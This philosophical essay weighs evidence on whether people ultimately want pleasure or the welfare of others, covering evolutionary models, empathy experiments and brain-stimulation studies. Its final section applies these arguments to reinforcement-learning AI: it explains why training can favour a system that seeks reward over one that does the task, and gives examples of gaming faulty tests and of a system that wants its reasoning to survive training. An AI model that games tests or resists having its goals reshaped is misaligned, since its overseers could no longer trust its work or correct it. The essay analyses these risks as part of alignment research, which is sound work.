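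Psychologists report that people routinely choose as if the results will please them more than they do. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection could have favoured this gap between the utility that drives choices and the utility people later experience. Hedonists can accept the gap if people overestimate how much pleasure they will get, but not if people choose things for reasons other than pleasure. The gap alone doesn't show which is the case.

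### A search for the best rewards

In the models above, economists work out the best utility function from assumptions about the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead searched for one by simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They gave learning agents thousands of reward functions, ran each agent for a simulated lifetime, and measured its fitness separately from its reward.

The hungry-thirsty world is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. An agent that eats stops being hungry for one step and gains one point of fitness. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep going back for water to go on eating.

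Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each giving a reward between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each agent learned by trial and error over 75,000 steps. The best function gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents are hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being both hungry and thirsty is slightly worse than being only hungry, though thirst doesn't directly affect fitness. Many reward functions did better than the best one based only on hunger, and all of them penalised thirst like this. The best penalty was 0.04. Agents with much larger penalties drank so often that they didn't eat enough.

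An agent rewarded only for eating could discover that water leads to food. But it has to drink, cross the grid and eat before it gets any reward, and it has only one lifetime to learn this. Water helps in every lifetime, so the reward function can include it from the start. The water's location changes, so each agent has to learn where it is. In Robson's model, individuals likewise inherit the value of outcomes and learn the odds of getting them.

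In a second world, food was inside boxes that the agents had to open. In one version, there was no food for the first half of an agent's life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions still rewarded opening boxes during this period, so the agents spent their early lives running between boxes and opening them for no benefit. When food appeared, they could collect it at once, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how. Singh and colleagues compare this behaviour with play and curiosity.

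These experiments show that rewarding other things can produce higher fitness than rewarding fitness alone. They don't show that natural selection would find such rewards, because Singh and colleagues chose the candidate rewards and tried every one. They also concern what trains an agent, and an agent trained by a reward for water doesn't necessarily want the reward.

### The value of other goals to limited agents

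If separate rewards make up for an agent's limits, they should become less useful as those limits disappear. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), using a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. They measured success only by the number of worms eaten, but could also reward the bird for doing things it hadn't done recently.

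They first varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A bird that couldn't plan moved at random, so its rewards made no difference. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always find a route to the worm, and did best with a reward for worms alone. In between, the reward for novelty helped a lot, because it kept the bird exploring when the worm was too far away to plan a route to it. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

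In the next experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. It also had no record of which corridors it had already checked. The results, converted to worms per 10,000 steps, were:

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for worms | fewer than 1 |
| Rewarded for worms and novelty | 745 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 1,153 |

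The bird rewarded only for worms did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as worms. The bird with this reward ate about two-thirds as many worms as the bird that could keep track of its search.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits would never need goals different from its designer's. Samuelson and Swinkels prove something similar for their simpler model, where an agent that judges its chances correctly does best by wanting only to reproduce. So in some circumstances, wanting only descendants would be best. But an animal in those circumstances would have to foresee how everything it did would affect its descendants, and no animal can do that.

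### Would pleasure be a better substitute than the child's safety?

Hedonists could use these results against Sober and Wilson. If wanting sweetness can work better than wanting descendants, then wanting to avoid one's own distress might work better for a parent than wanting to keep the child out of danger. Parents notice their own distress immediately, but they can easily be wrong about whether a child is safe.

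However, a woman can learn something about a berry from its sweetness that she may have no other way of knowing. Dread at the lake, unlike the pain of a burn, comes from a belief about the danger, so it is misplaced if that belief is wrong and can't make up for ignorance in this case. The simulations and economic models therefore give no reason to expect selection to favour relief over the child's safety as an ultimate desire.

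Dread could help in other cases. A parent may feel uneasy about a stranger or a child's cough because of signs the parent hasn't consciously noticed. But the parent can treat the unease as evidence that something is wrong and still want the child's safety for its own sake.

It is therefore plausible that selection made parents want their children to be safe. A parent can tell whether a child is safe, and act to protect it, without predicting how many grandchildren will be born. This helps explain why Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't imply a desire for descendants, but it doesn't answer Stich's objections to the argument.

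### When the environment changes

A desire for a substitute helps only while the substitute is correlated with what matters for fitness. In the example of the woman choosing foods, sweetness was a correct guide 90% of the time. Suppose that in a modern supermarket it is correct only 40% of the time. Her taste would then lead her to the right choice 41% of the time, and she would do better to choose by the effects on her descendants, even if she still judged those correctly only 60% of the time.

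Sweeteners aren't necessarily bad for fitness, though. An ancestor who filled up on something sweet without calories might have starved, but someone today who would otherwise drink too much sugar may be healthier using sweeteners. Contraception more clearly reduces fitness, since it usually means fewer children. For most of human history, people who wanted sex were likely to have children whether or not they wanted them, so there was less need for a separate desire to have them. That is no longer true. But couples who use contraception want sex without a pregnancy and get it, so they aren't mistaken about what they want.

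If people who want children for their own sake now have more of them, and if differences in that desire are partly genetic, selection should make the desire more common over many generations. The result would probably still be a desire for children, not for descendants as such.

Rewards that change within a lifetime could respond faster. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to improve an agent's reward function while the agent learns, but they still judged the agent by a goal its designer had set. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tried to do without a fixed goal in a simulated world of creatures called Ents, which eat, grow, reproduce and die. He didn't just reward them for having offspring, because an Ent would have to do many things right before it got any reward, and was unlikely to do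 them all by chance.

Each Ent in Bailey's program inherits from its mother weights for different kinds of reward and expectations of how much of each it will get. It adjusts both based on its own experience and passes the new versions on to its young. Bailey then changed the conditions to threaten the population's survival. The program did not reward survival itself, but the Ents gave up a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but turned out to harm them, did more of what helped them, and responded appropriately to unfamiliar objects.

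The Ents could adapt this quickly in part because they passed on what they had learned. People can do this through teaching and custom, but not through their genes. A woman who learns to avoid sugary drinks can keep them out of the house, but her children will still be born with a taste for sugar.

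## What do experiments show about what people and animals want?

If natural selection gave people ultimate desires for things in the world, they should sometimes work for those things even when they could get the good feeling without them. Psychologists have tested this indirectly by showing students a stranger in pain, asking people whether they would live in a machine that made them happy, and letting rats and a few patients stimulate parts of their own brains.

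### Elaine and the electric shocks

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, over what looked like closed-circuit television. Elaine was acting, and the students saw a videotape. She was supposed to do ten rounds of a memory task while receiving electric shocks. She appeared to find the shocks very unpleasant, and after the second round she said that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

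Batson varied how easily the women could escape. Half of them believed that they had to watch only two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. The others expected to watch all ten if they refused. He also varied how much empathy they felt, by which he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. Half of the women read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, and the others read one suggesting that she was quite unlike them. With 11 women in each group, these were the proportions who offered to take the shocks:

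| | Elaine unlike them (less empathy) | Elaine like them (more empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

A woman who wanted only to end her own distress at the sight of Elaine should have left when she could. Most of the women who felt less empathy did leave. But ten of the eleven who felt more empathy and were free to go offered to take the shocks.

In a second experiment, Batson's team changed what the women thought they were feeling by giving each a pill that did nothing. Those told it would make them uneasy attributed their distress to the pill and took the rest of their reaction to be sympathy for Elaine. Those told it would make them feel warm and sensitive took themselves to be mainly distressed. When leaving was easy, 83% of the sympathetic women offered to help, compared with 33% of the distressed ones. When leaving was hard, the figures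 were 58% and 75%. Batson's theory doesn't explain why sympathetic women would help less when they couldn't leave, but with twelve women in each group, the drop from 83% to 58% is a difference of three people.

Batson's explanation, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. He connects empathy with parental care in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009). If sympathy for strangers grew out of the concern that made our ancestors good parents, the experiments bear on Sober and Wilson's argument even though no parents or children took part.

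### Guilt

Sober and Wilson were not persuaded because, as Brunero reports, they thought an empathic woman might expect to feel guilty if she left. Leaving would spare her the sight of Elaine but not the guilt. She would then be like Stich's parent who helps in order to avoid future pain, the hedonist against whom the argument about reliability is weakest.

In experiments published in 1988, Batson and his colleagues gave some participants an excuse not to help by telling them that most of the others asked had said no. Anyone helping mainly to avoid guilt should have found it easier to refuse after hearing this. People with little empathy did help much less when they had the excuse, but it made far less difference to people with a lot of empathy.

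This is good evidence against a simple fear of blame. It is weaker evidence against guilt in general, because someone who feels strongly for a person in trouble may expect to feel guilty whatever other people did, and may not accept the excuse the experimenter supplies.

### Cheering oneself up

Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist, proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to feel better. If so, people who expect something else to cheer them up should have less reason to help.

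Batson tested this in a 1989 experiment, which *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) describes in detail. The experimenters told some participants that they were about to watch a video of a kind known to cause "strong feelings of happiness and pleasure", and told others that theirs would make them moderately sad. Each participant named a film or programme of the right kind, and the experimenter assured them that the video would be similar. Checks confirmed that people expected the happy video to lift their mood. Those who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help.

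Sober and Wilson replied that people are usually sad *about* something, and that not just any pleasant experience will relieve it. A father waiting for news from a hospital doesn't expect a comedy to make him feel better. Perhaps the participants wanted only to stop being sad, and thought that this particular sadness would last until the person in need got help. Batson answered that his experiments on escape had already refuted this. May rightly disagrees, because a person who expects to stay sad after leaving the room has no reason to leave.

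May then considers whether these hedonists might want only a better mood and believe, for some reason, that only helping could provide it. He thinks this belief is implausible and compares it to a simpler case. Suppose people who have just heard a joke are more likely to choose a comedy when they can watch anything they like. It is much more natural to say that the joke made them want a comedy than to say that they want any kind of entertainment but wrongly believe that only comedies are entertaining.

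Alternatively, the participants might want *relief from this sadness by this person's being helped*. But then the other person's welfare is part of what they want for its own sake, and the explanation is no longer egoistic. May compares two desires. Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and enjoy it, whether or not she does. His desire is selfish even though it involves Lisa. Liz wants a game of tennis that she and her friend will both enjoy. Her desire can't be satisfied unless her friend benefits too, so a consistent egoist can't allow for it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Stich and two colleagues find a desire that *I* be the one to end my friend's suffering hard to classify, and conclude that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague.

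May's choice leaves out a possibility. The father at the hospital may want only to stop feeling terrible and correctly believe that nothing but good news will do it. His belief needn't be odd, and his desire needn't be about his child. Similarly, a patient whose headache responds to only one drug still wants only to be rid of the headache. A hedonist would have to explain why only good news relieves the father, since the obvious explanation is that he wants his child to be well. Stich's hedonists answer that people evolved to feel that way.

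In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that a memory-training procedure would make them forget the appeal for help they had just heard. Someone who wanted only to be rid of the sadness could then refuse to help and still expect the sadness to go away. Participants who felt a lot of empathy still tended to help. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to offering the parent at the lake a pill that removes all bad feelings about the child. The test works only if participants believed the training would work and considered the promised relief when they decided whether to help.

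### Seeing oneself in the other person

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues later argued in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997) that people who take someone else's point of view come to see more of themselves in that person. They called this feeling "oneness". If helping Elaine feels like helping part of oneself, it may not be selfless.

In their first study, 90 students each described someone of their own sex who was a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose among seven levels of help, from none, to an apartment guide or a few hours' driving, to taking the person in for days or longer. They also rated their empathy, distress, sadness and oneness with the person. Across this study and two others, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into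 account.

Batson disputed this with his own experiments, in which he found no sign that a merging of self and other explained the help. *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping*, a comment on his experiments, objected that he had not measured the alternatives properly. Its analysis of old and new data attributed costly help to self-other overlap and found that empathy alone led at best to "superficial helping".

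Even if the statistics are right, it isn't clear that they help egoists. The students only said what they would do for an imagined friend and didn't have to do it. People also feel both more empathy and more oneness towards those they are close to, so it is hard to tell from ratings alone which of the two makes them help. The bigger problem is conceptual, as May argues in a separate paper on merging. Cialdini and his colleagues say that the merger involves only people's ideas of who they are, and that people don't feel pain in their own foot when a friend stubs a toe. So a woman who takes Elaine's place knows that the shocks will now hurt her instead. Hedonism says that people want *their own* pleasure and freedom from pain, and she gets more pain by trading places, even if she sees a great deal of herself in Elaine.

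Cialdini and his colleagues also appeal to inclusive fitness. They suggest that the "self" in self-interest can be found in the genes that one person shares with another, so helping a relative can be selfish. This is what Blackburn called the biologist's fallacy, since a man who wants his sister to have somewhere to live isn't thinking about the genes they share.

### Why the verdicts differ

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, conclude that empathy produces truly altruistic motivation. May thinks that the experiments rule out every plausible explanation that is properly egoistic, and that it is therefore reasonable to reject egoism even if we can't say exactly what empathic people want. He adds that an alternative counts against altruism only if it is about as plausible, since even the hypothesis that an evil demon makes us all selfish is consistent with the data.

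Sober and Wilson agree that the experiments refute simple kinds of egoism, but say that more complex kinds may survive. They think experimenters can easily show that people will give up money or reputation to help someone, but have much more trouble ruling out internal rewards such as avoiding guilt. Stich calls Batson's case for altruism the most careful anyone has made, but is "not entirely convinced" that Batson has ruled out every alternative.

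Cialdini and colleagues reasonably object that Batson tested distress, guilt and sadness in separate sets of experiments. Each time, he showed only that the motive he was testing didn't explain the help in that situation. A person might still act from distress in one situation and guilt in another, and never from altruism. May notes that Batson assumes one explanation should cover all the experiments.

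A hedonist who relies on this reply has to suppose that whenever an experimenter removes one selfish motive, another happens to take over, mainly in people who feel a lot of empathy. That is possible, but altruism explains the same results with one motive. The experiments therefore favour altruism without proving it, and together they are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

Some doubts concern the experiments themselves, including the small groups in the early ones. Many later experiments tried to raise empathy by telling some people to imagine how the other person felt and others to stay objective. A 2020 review by William McAuliffe and colleagues found that the instructions to imagine hardly increased empathy compared with no instructions. The difference arose mostly because trying to stay objective lowered empathy. Most people seem to feel for others unless they try not to.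 This doesn't undermine Batson's hypothesis, but it means these experiments mostly compared people's usual empathy with reduced empathy. Batson also doesn't claim that all helping is altruistic. *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) mentions his work on religious outlooks, in which the helping associated with one outlook was consistent with altruism but also with other explanations.

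Stich also points out that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, and that Americans are often unusual compared with people in other cultures. One altruistic student would refute hedonism as a universal claim. But Sober and Wilson's argument predicts that parents everywhere want their children to be safe, and these experiments can't confirm that.

Stich describes another way students could have come to want to help, based on a proposal by the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Sripada proposes that evolution gave people a mechanism for acquiring ultimate desires to follow the local rules, whatever they are. If those rules require people to help strangers in pain, some of them will want to do so for its own sake, while people elsewhere may not. Parental love could still be innate.

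### Choosing a pleasant illusion

The philosopher Robert Nozick described his experience machine in 1974. A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and has whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it is real. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in because we want to do these things, not only to feel as if we were doing them. He was mainly interested in what is valuable, but his example also bears on what people want. If people wanted only pleasure, they should plug in, because the machine offers a lifetime of pleasure without the things that usually bring it.

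When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people in 2018 whether they would plug into Nozick's experience machine, 71% said no. Hedonists can explain these refusals without conceding that people wanted something other than pleasure. Those who refused may have expected the machine to break down, doubted that anyone could make them as happy as Nozick promised, or found the tank and the electrodes repellent.

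Felipe De Brigard (2010) thought that people might refuse to enter an experience machine simply because they were attached to the lives they had, so he reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that a stranger, Mr Smith, comes to the door and tells them that they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can return to their real lives, or stay connected and have the memory of this conversation removed. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

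Hindriks and Douven varied the device, offering some people a pill that would give them pleasant experiences and others a pill that would improve how well they functioned in general.

| Choice | Proportion choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 29% |
| Take a pill for pleasant experiences | 53% |
| Take a pill to function better | 89% |
| Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
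| Stay in the machine instead of being an artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Stay in the machine instead of being in prison | 87% |

About half of the people De Brigard asked would have stayed in his machine, even when a life of luxury was waiting for them outside. If people refused Nozick's machine only because they wanted their lives to be real, nearly as many should have wanted to leave De Brigard's as refused Nozick's. De Brigard concluded that many people prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. Refusing Nozick's machine is therefore much weaker evidence that people care about reality.

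But it doesn't follow that they care only about pleasure. Suppose Mr Smith tells a woman that her husband isn't real, and she stays anyway because she doesn't want to lose him. She may be attached to *him* and not to the pleasure of his company. A hedonist will say that she stays because she expects to be miserable without him. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right, because nobody knows why each person answered as they did.

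The 13% who chose prison should be the hardest for a hedonist to explain, since it is hard to imagine they expected to enjoy it more. But they were only a few students, and choosing prison in a questionnaire has no consequences. Some of the 54% who would leave for an unknown life may simply have hoped it would be better.

The pill results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine, although both offered pleasant experiences. Perhaps people trust a pill more than a machine. Or perhaps they thought that someone who takes a pill still leads a real life with real friends, in which case they refused the machine partly for Nozick's reason. The pill for functioning better was popular, which shows at least that people don't object to chemical help as such.

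The size of the majority matters less than whether anyone refuses the machine despite trusting it completely and expecting more pleasure inside it. One such person would be enough to show that not everyone wants only pleasure. People like this probably exist, and many philosophers count themselves among them, but we can't identify them from the surveys.

Even a refusal of that kind would be consistent with reinforcement hedonism. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that we came to want real friends and real achievements because they have usually made us happy, and that we go on wanting them even in cases like the machine, where they would make no difference to our happiness. He was defending the theory that only happiness is good for us, but Garson could say much the same about desire.

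### Wanting without liking

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Since rats can't say what they enjoy, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses these reactions to measure how much a rat likes a taste. He measures how much a rat wants a food by how hard the rat works for it or how much it eats.

When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't fed them. But they still licked their lips when sugar water touched their tongues. Mice bred to have unusually high dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but their faces gave no sign that they liked it more. As Garson summarises the research, wanting depends on a dopamine pathway in the brain, while liking depends on receptors for the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals.

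Something similar seems to happen in people. Garson mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively take more of their medicine, L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine. They don't greatly enjoy it, and some may realise this. Timothy Schroeder and colleagues concluded from such evidence in 2012 that hedonism is false, because a person can want to do something without any signal of pleasure or pain.

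Garson thinks this goes too far. Hedonists say that people pursue what they *expect* to enjoy, so a patient who gets little pleasure from a pill is not a counterexample, just as the scalding shower was not. A counterexample would be someone who strongly wanted a thing but believed it would bring no pleasure at all. Berridge told Garson that he knew of no well-documented case. Researchers have separated wanting from liking in rats, but Garson thinks that to refute inferential hedonism conclusively, they would have to separate wanting from *expected* pleasure completely, and in a human.

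Berridge's group has since come closer in rats. In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow and colleagues stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave it electric shocks. The rats became attracted to the rod and kept returning to touch it, although it hurt them every time. They are unlikely to have learned to expect pleasure from the rod itself. But rats can't tell us what they expect, and the stimulation might have made them expect something good from the rod each time.

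It is also unclear whether this kind of wanting is a desire in the philosophers' sense. Berridge often puts "wanting" in quotation marks to mean the pull of a sight or smell on an animal, whether or not the animal has a goal in mind. The desires that hedonists and their opponents argue about combine with beliefs, as the parent's desire for the child's safety combines with a belief about the ladder. A smoker who has decided to quit may feel his hand move towards the packet without wanting a cigarette in that sense. If the pull isn't a desire, it shows only that some of what people do doesn't come from their desires, which hedonists could accept.

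The result is a bigger problem for reinforcement hedonism. On Berridge's account, a drug can make an addict want it more over the years while the pleasure stays the same or fades. If this wanting counts as an ultimate desire, something other than pleasure must be strengthening it. Garson can still say that the addict enjoys the *thought* of the drug, but would then have to show that this enjoyment grows along with the craving.

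### Rats at the lever

The most famous evidence for hedonism in animals was discovered by accident in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where they had passed a weak current through an electrode in its brain. They then gave rats a lever that switched on the current, and one rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. In a later experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats that could eat for only one hour a day spent so much of that hour pressing the lever that some starved.

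Pressing a lever shows that a rat wants the current, not that it enjoys it. But for years people called these parts of the brain pleasure centres, so it was natural to conclude that the rats cared more about pleasure than about staying alive. Morillo relied on this kind of research when she argued that we ultimately want reward events in the brain. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein watched rats' faces for signs of liking and disgust, using electrodes that made the rats eat as well as work for more current. The current made them eat much more, but they didn't seem to like the food any better, and sometimes showed more disgust.

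A few people have had similar electrodes, and their reports are mixed. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave patients buttons to stimulate themselves in experiments that doctors would now consider unethical. One man pressed his up to 1,500 times in three hours. Another pressed frantically and said he felt as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. In the 1980s, doctors described a woman with an electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and wore a sore into the finger she used. Some patients reported pleasant feelings, but few described as much pleasure as their pressing would suggest.

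Hedonists can say that the patients were pursuing a pleasure that always seemed about to arrive, while their opponents can say that the current produced the urge directly. On either account, hedonists can no longer treat lever-pressing as proof that animals want pleasure above everything else. Lever-pressing also doesn't show that a rat eating an ordinary meal wants the signal in its brain. The current interferes with a system that normally makes the rat want food, so the rat's behavior under stimulation may be weak evidence of what it wanted before.

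### Which kinds of hedonism are left?

The most familiar kind of hedonism, which says people help because it is the easiest way to stop feeling bad, fares worst. The women who could have walked away from Elaine had an easier way to stop feeling bad, and so did the students who expected a happy video. Hedonists do better if they add that people help to relieve guilt or a special kind of sadness. But they still have to explain why people who feel a lot of empathy help even when they have a good excuse not to, or expect to forget the experience.

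The experiments don't rule out Stich's hedonist with the fixed state, who would act like an altruist in all of them, or a hedonist with many selfish motives, each of which could lead him to help when another doesn't. To tell these hedonists from ordinary altruists, we would need evidence about what happens between a person's belief that someone is in danger and the decision to help, and counting how many people volunteer can't provide it.

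Unlike the examples of Elaine and the experience machine, Berridge's rat experiments could undermine reinforcement hedonism. If dopamine can strengthen a desire without any pleasure, only the weaker version of the view can be true, in which pleasure is one of several influences on desire.

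## Do the arguments carry over to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning?

Suppose a company trains an AI system to repair faulty software. The system reads a report of the fault and rewrites the program. A grader, which here is a set of automated tests, then returns a reward of 1 if the new program passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call each attempt an episode. After many thousands of episodes, the system repairs most faults. It may have come to want working programs, much as a parent may want a safe child. Or it may want the reward and repair programs only as a means to it, as hedonists say that parents rescue their children only to feel better. (A system "wants" an outcome, in this sense, if it chooses actions because it expects them to lead to that outcome. It needn't feel anything.)

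People who try to predict which of these training will produce often compare training with evolution or with human learning.

### Training as evolution and training as learning

| | Natural selection | Learning within one life | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genes in a population | One person's brain | The numbers that make up a policy |
| What decides which changes last | Surviving descendants | Reward signals in the brain, perhaps including pleasure | Reward |
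| What the result might want | A safe child, or relief from dread | A friend's company, or the pleasure of it | A working program, or reward |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of people's taste for sweet and fatty food, which stopped leading them to eat healthily once they could make Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way as they become more capable. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the argument as saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from how selection or training produced it.

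The comparison between evolution and AI training has some mathematical basis. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a slight change to each of the system's numbers would affect its score, then shifts them all in the direction that improves it. Buckman points out in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution does the same on average, because the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness.

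The comparison with human learning suggests a closer connection between what training rewards and what the system ends up wanting. Quintin Pope, who prefers this comparison, gives the example of someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them. This person probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks that gaining much more power wouldn't change that.

### Pope's case against the evolutionary analogy

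Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that evolution acted on human desires only indirectly, through genes. Genes build a brain with certain ways of learning and certain reward signals, and the brain then acquires desires from experience. Once we know how a person learns, what their brain treats as rewarding and what surroundings they grew up in, we learn nothing more about their desires from evolution. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the policy directly, as learning adjusts the brain.

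Pope adds that we have far more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have learned to want things, each in slightly different circumstances, and we can watch it happen, whereas humans evolved only once, under conditions that nobody can observe. In his predictions, he gave human learning a weight of about 60%, human evolution about 4%, and the rest to other sources such as economics. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

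He also thinks evolution had almost no chance of making people want reproductive success, because none of our ancestors had the idea of inclusive fitness. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had made a similar point. The paper distinguishes the objective a training process scores from the objective the trained system pursues, and uses evolution to illustrate how the two can differ. But in a passage that Pope quotes, it notes that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, let alone how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so evolution would have had to build that knowledge into the brain. An AI system may have much better information about what its training rewards.

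In a later post, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to the examples of modern food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ancestral world as the training environment and the modern world as the deployment environment. But a child who grows up today learns throughout life, so Pope counts ancestral and modern people as separate training runs. He estimates that a brain makes over a billion small updates in the time evolution makes one. This is a good objection to the example of ice cream, because people learn to like ice cream by eating it. The example shows that an inborn reward signal can lead to bad results in new surroundings, but not that a trained policy will pursue something unexpected.

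Defenders of the analogy think Pope asks too much of it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since we can nearly always find some difference in mechanism. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a post replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead suggests that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals for a trait, because a breeder, unlike natural selection, has a result in mind.

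Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe differences between evolution and training in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. Everything natural selection built into us had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends, and genes for being a real friend were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers directly, so it could produce many friendly-sounding responses without any real concern for people. If this is right, evolution favoured sincere motives for a reason that doesn't apply to training. But the same extra capacity could let training store thousands of separate habits instead of one general desire for reward, so the capacity doesn't favour reward-seeking in particular.

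Pope is probably right that training works more like learning than like evolution. But Sober and Wilson's argument about reliability applies to any process that strengthens whatever scores better, including reinforcement learning, so we can use it without accepting the rest of the evolutionary analogy.

### Reward takes the place of survival

Sober and Wilson expected a parent who wants the child safe to be more reliable than one who wants relief, because natural selection favors parents whose children survive, and relief is only a proxy for their survival.

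The word "reward" suggests pleasure, so it is tempting to compare a reward-seeking system to a hedonistic parent. But in training, the process scores reward itself. A working program matters only because it usually earns reward, so it is now the intended task that serves as the substitute. If two episodes are identical except that one program really works and the other merely passes the tests, both earn 1 and training strengthens both equally. In the terms used for the bacterium, reward screens off the task:

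*P*(behaviour becomes more common | reward and task) = *P*(behaviour becomes more common | reward).

The principle that favoured altruism in parents can therefore favour reward-seeking in AI systems. As before, it does so when what is rewarded sometimes differs from what the task requires, the system can judge what will be rewarded at least as accurately as whether the program works, and other things are equal.

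Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the same reasoning to motives that are closer still to what training scores. In many methods, training strengthens an action at time *t* according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

If the discount factor *γ* is 0.5, an action that brings a reward of 1 at once has a return of 1, and one that brings a reward of 1.5 a step later has a return of 0.75. Training strengthens the first action more, although the second leads to more reward. So a system that wants a high return for each action would do better in training than one that wants as much reward as possible. Training would favor a system even more if it wanted its own way of thinking to survive training and influence what it does once people use it.

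A similar problem arises with descendants, which are closer to fitness than a child's safety is, but that closeness wasn't enough. Whether an AI system comes to want its reward or its return also depends on whether it can form the idea and accurately judge what will produce it.

### A faulty grader

An invented example shows when seeking reward would be an advantage. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 episodes, only a working program passes the tests. In the other 10, the tests are faulty, so a working program fails and something else passes. One system always tries to make the program work and always succeeds, while another always tries to get the reward.

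| | Task-seeker's score | Reward-seeker's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty episodes, reward-seeker makes no mistakes | 90 | 100 |
| 10 faulty episodes, thinking about the grader causes failure 12% of the time | 90 | 88 |
| No faulty episodes, and thinking about the grader costs nothing | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, the reward-seeker's advantage is exactly the value given by the formula for the bacterium's detectors, (1 − *r*)(2*a* − 1), when both detectors are perfectly accurate and the substitute is a correct guide 90% of the time. In the second row, the reward-seeker loses because it spends effort guessing what the tests reward and sometimes guesses wrongly, like a bacterium whose oxygen detector is less accurate than its rival's depth detector. In the third row, the scores tie, so something other than selection must determine which motive the system ends up with, such as which it had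 first or which is simpler for the network to represent.

In this example, the reward-seeker wins if thinking about the grader causes failure less often than the grader is faulty, assuming the reward-seeker can always tell what a faulty grader will accept. If it can tell only half the time, it scores 95 before we subtract the failures caused by the extra thinking, and it loses if those failures occur in more than about 5% of episodes.

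A system can score 100 without wanting reward. If the faulty tests all have the same flaw, such as accepting any program that prints "OK", training can produce a system that prints "OK" whenever it meets such a test and otherwise tries to make programs work. But if every faulty test has a different flaw, a fixed habit won't help, and a system has to work out what each test will accept. Schulz made the same point about reflexes and desires in animals.

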